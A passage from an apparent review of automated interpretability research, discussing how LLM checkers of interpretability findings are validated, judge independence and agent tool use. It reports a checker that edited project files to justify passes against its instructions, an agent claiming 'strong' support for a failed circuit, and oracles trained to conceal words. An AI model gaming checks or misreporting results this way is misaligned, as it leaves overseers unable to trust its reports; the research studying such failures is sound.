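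### What checks the checker?

If one language model writes an explanation and another approves it, someone still has to find out whether the second model is reliable. If a third model does that check, someone has to test its reliability too.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a checker based on Claude Code for whole interpretability projects. It reads the report, reruns the code, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data. On 30 projects, it found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 others. In one replication of the IOI study, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's. When the checker could read the projects but not run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

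Early versions of the checker also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting the checker's access to files and passing a project only if three separate runs agreed. The comparison with human reviewers is also limited, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one of them reviewed each project.

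A checker can also consistently miss what it should find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on the activations of models hiding a known word and learned not to report that word. An oracle's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, unless the oracle has found similar things before.

The best way out of the regress is to test interpretations against the studied model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tests explanations of behaviour this way. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, and an agent suspected that the parameter names were misleading it. When the names were changed to a and b, the error occurred in one of 30 responses. This test doesn't require a judge to find the explanation convincing, although a language model may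 still have to recognise the error in each response. Interchange interventions can test claims about mechanisms in a similar way, because a program can compare the network's answer with the proposed algorithm's.

Turning an English explanation into a test still requires judgement. The agent with the spam network could have run its planned experiment perfectly without testing its claim. A person can check this step by reading the plan before the experiment runs, which takes much less time than redoing the analysis.

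Researchers can measure how often a checker fails by planting errors. They could swap the labels of two attention heads, or change one claim in a correct explanation, and count how many of these errors the checker catches. They should also include correct explanations, since a checker that rejects everything would catch every error. The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, which may be easier to catch than the ones agents actually make.

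Human spot checks can catch unexpected mistakes, but people are slow and miss things. The reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study took an average of 2.2 hours per project and overlooked many of the problems that the checker found. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved projects are faulty, people would have to examine about 300 chosen at random and find no faults, which would take about 660 hours at that rate. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a different role for people, testing whether explanations help experts notice a model's errors. For example, a doctor might see that a diagnosis rests on an assumption that doesn't fit the patient. This would test usefulness directly, but it is a research proposal without results.

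Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false explanations. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%, but if they make the same errors, both will still accept 10%. Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini score each description and kept the lower score, which makes it harder for either model to favour its own work. The result agreed well with human ratings (κ = 0.76). But these judges had the correct description to compare with, so their agreement with people doesn't show that they could recognise a false explanation without it. Judges from different companies also aren't necessarily independent, since Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised the IOI circuit.

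### What newer agents and models change

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that agents improved on one-shot descriptions of features in Gemma 2 models and weight-sparse transformers. The agents tested competing descriptions of a feature on prompts designed to distinguish between them. The improvement doesn't contradict the result from Haklay and colleagues, because describing what activates a feature is easier than explaining a component's role in a circuit.

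Other systems automate the slow work of reading attribution graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to group them. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, it produced a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs and had another model pick out interesting ones for people to review. Using an unreliable judge this way is sensible because a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time, but nobody will see an important graph that the judge misses. *Circuit Oracle* answers questions in plain English by following connections through the graph. Its evaluation includes finding words that models have learned to conceal, where the correct answer is known.

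Better models haven't made every interpretability tool useful to agents. In *Would this change your answer?*, activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs didn't help Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the effects of prompt changes. The tools still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the agent used them. Their outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA texts explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Agents could only read activations in this experiment, so the result doesn't apply to patching. In *Pando*, however, gradient-based attribution raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when models gave no explanation or a misleading one.

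Newer models' code will probably crash less often, which would remove one of the main obstacles Khan and colleagues found. Memorisation is likely to get worse, though, because each generation of models can train on more published circuits. Khan and colleagues chose their Llama circuit partly because its paper appeared after the proprietary models' reported training cutoffs, but they have since published their benchmark's answers. Researchers will have to keep finding or building new circuits to test new agents fairly.
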